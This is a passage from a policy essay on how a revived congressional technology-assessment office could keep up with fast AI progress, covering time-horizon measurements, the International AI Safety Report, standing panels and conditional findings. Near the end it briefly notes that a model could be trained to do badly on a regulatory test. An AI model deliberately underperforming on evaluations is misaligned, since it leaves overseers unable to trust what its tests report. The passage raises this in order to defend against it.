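Equal percentage increases in task length are not equally difficult for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for models than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases.

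OpenAI's data on its own researchers, published in *Research acceleration* (2026), give some idea of the gap between tests and use. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of roughly two to four hours in daily work, about a tenth of the 27 hours in METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter success rate of 80% and puts the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Those ratios are uncertain, because Naam estimated the benchmark figures from a general index of AI capability, and real requests probably include some that nobody could complete. It is still believable that AI does worse in use than in tests, and most employers probably get less out of it than OpenAI's researchers, who are unusually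 good at using it.

An assessor cannot correct for this gap by dividing METR's figure by ten. As METR points out, some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. A model that improves from 60% to 90% on such a task might have no effect on employment, and a later model that reaches 99% might have a very large one.

### Findings that date and findings that last

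Findings about what AI can do and what it costs go out of date first. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. These are the heaviest users, and the price of a given piece of work can fall a long way during an assessment. A committee that saw only the $23,000 figure might therefore wrongly conclude that the software is too expensive to threaten clerks' jobs.

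Findings about the law usually last much longer than estimates of how widely a technology is used. In *The Electronic Supervisor*, OTA's estimate of how many office workers employers were monitoring soon became useless. But OTA also found that federal law left employers largely free to monitor them, and Congress has still not passed a general law on the subject.

A study of AI and junior office jobs could make similar findings now. Federal law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but it does not require them to disclose that they have stopped hiring. Unemployment insurance generally depends on past earnings, so a graduate who never gets a first job cannot claim it. If AI reduces hiring more than it causes layoffs, much of the loss will fall on people whom neither law protects, whether the systems arrive in 2027 or 2032.

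The same study could identify who would have to act. States run unemployment insurance within federal rules, so Congress could not fix the problem alone, and many state legislatures meet for only a few months a year. Knowing this in advance could save a committee a lot of time.

These findings could also become outdated if later systems replaced experienced managers instead of juniors, because the losses would then fall on different people, most of whom could claim unemployment insurance. Congress is less likely to notice that a model has improved than that it has changed a law. An office could therefore print its findings about capabilities and prices in a separate supplement with an expiry date, and replace the supplement every few months without revising the rest of the report.

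### The International AI Safety Report

An international project already combines long reports with shorter updates. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a regular review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and the British government provides its secretariat. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Advisers were nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, one each, but the experts who wrote the report had full control of its content.

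The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, was out of date before it appeared. Writing finished in early December 2024, and about two weeks later OpenAI announced unexpectedly strong results for its o3 model. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, had to add a note about the results at the front.

The project then began publishing "key updates". The International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025), on capabilities and their implications for risk, came out on October 15, 2025. The *Second key update* (2025), on safeguards and risk management, followed on November 25. The second full edition appeared on February 3, 2026. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

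The updates helped, but they left a gap of more than eight months after the first edition. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow about fivefold in that time. The updates also had far fewer writers. The November update lists two lead writers and 11 others (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen people can agree on a text faster than 100 can, but they are more likely to miss something outside their own fields.

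The full report also became narrower between editions. The first had chapters on six systemic risks: to jobs, the environment, privacy, copyright, competition between companies, and the balance of AI research between countries. The second had chapters on only two, jobs and human autonomy. A narrower report is easier to keep current, but a technology assessment should cover most of the subjects that were dropped.

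Like OTA, the project makes no policy recommendations. It also does not compare options for any particular legislature, so an American office could use it for much of its description of AI but would still have to work out what Congress could do about it.

An office that updates its assessments often may also overreact to new results. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, then wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this already felt much too conservative. A new model had been measured at about 12 hours, though its true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 5 to 66. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original forecast. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks had changed, but an office that rewrote its conclusions in March might have had to rewrite them again in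 November.

### Standing panels and two-week answers

OTA assembled a new advisory panel for each major study. A standing panel would save the time this took and could meet every few months to check whether earlier findings still held. The United Nations has created a 40-member standing panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. It published a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI. The panel warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it too late to use it, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and a standing panel can shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

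A standing panel would match some subjects poorly, since a group suited to a study of office jobs would know little about courts or elections. Its members might also be slow to overturn conclusions they had already endorsed. The same people also tend to end up on every panel. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the Safety Report, so a legislator who reads both gets less independent advice than it seems. An office could reduce these problems by keeping a core of six or seven members, replacing two or three of them each year, and adding specialists for each study.

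H.R. 10946, the bill to revive OTA, includes a faster remedy, a two-week deadline for answering members' questions. That is enough time to explain existing research or check a claim in a lobbyist's letter, but not to do much new work. Britain's POST gives outside reviewers ten working days to comment on a briefing, which would take up the whole two weeks. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon.

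Short answers also depend on earlier, longer work. OTA could quickly tell members of Congress how a clean air provision would affect their states because its staff already knew the subject. If an office spent all its time on two-week answers, its staff would gradually know less about the subjects they covered. An office should reserve part of its staff for full studies, and mark each quick answer with its date and whether anyone outside the office has reviewed it.

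### Conditional findings

An office could also do the slow part of the work before anyone knows when it will be needed. In a conditional finding, assessors state what would probably follow if AI reached a specified capability and which options Congress would then have. They publish this in advance, and it applies once someone establishes that a system has reached that capability.

For junior office jobs, the condition might be that employers can buy a system that completes 90% of two-day office tasks without supervision, for less than a junior employee costs. The finding would describe the likely effect on hiring, the people whom existing law would not protect, and the advantages and drawbacks of paying employers to train them. If the condition were met, the office would notify the relevant committees, which could start from a finished analysis instead of requesting a new one.

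The earlier cross-impact example shows why this saves work. It gave a 0.40 chance of a large fall in hiring, partly because such systems had only a 0.4 chance of arriving within three years. If new tests raised that second chance to 0.8, the chance of a large fall in hiring would become 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.60, and the training subsidy would reduce it by 0.32 instead of 0.16. An analyst could make this revision in a few minutes, because the other two estimates (0.7 if the systems arrive and 0.2 if they do not) describe how employers behave, which usually changes more slowly.

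AI companies already use a version of this method. Many have frameworks under which they promise stronger safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous capability. The number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, but nobody is sure how well they work, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

It is hard to tell when a model has met a condition. Suppose Congress had chosen a time horizon of eight hours as the threshold. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. Cotra gives about 12 hours for its successor, with an interval from 5 to 66. Both intervals include eight hours, so nobody could have been sure whether either model had passed the threshold. Results also depend on how testers set up the test. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3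 rose from 70.3% to 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so it would have met a condition of 80% only with the adapted setup.

An office could wait until the bottom of the confidence interval passes the threshold. If the bottom is half the central estimate, this delays action by one doubling, or about 3.6 months at the current rate. That delay is reasonable to avoid a mistake if the condition triggers a tax or a ban. If it only prompts a hearing, a false alarm does very little harm, so the office should use the central estimate.

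Developers would also know which test mattered, so they could train a model to do well on it, or have it do badly if passing would bring regulation. The office should keep some tasks secret and also look for evidence from trial customers. It would have to pay somebody to do the testing, since METR does not promise to measure every important model.

Conditional findings take more work than ordinary ones, and some of that work will be wasted on conditions that never occur. Four conditions with three policy options each would require 12 analyses, and OTA's reviewers found that many of its reports barely analysed the options under a single condition. Two or three conditions per study would be more realistic. The panel and outside reviewers should examine the conditional findings before publication, because there may be no time afterwards.

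The office would also need a rule about who decides whether a condition has been met. If the Board had to vote, either party could delay the decision, and members would probably argue about the policy while claiming to argue about the test. A better rule would have the Board approve the conditions at the start and let the director announce when a system meets one, with the evidence attached.
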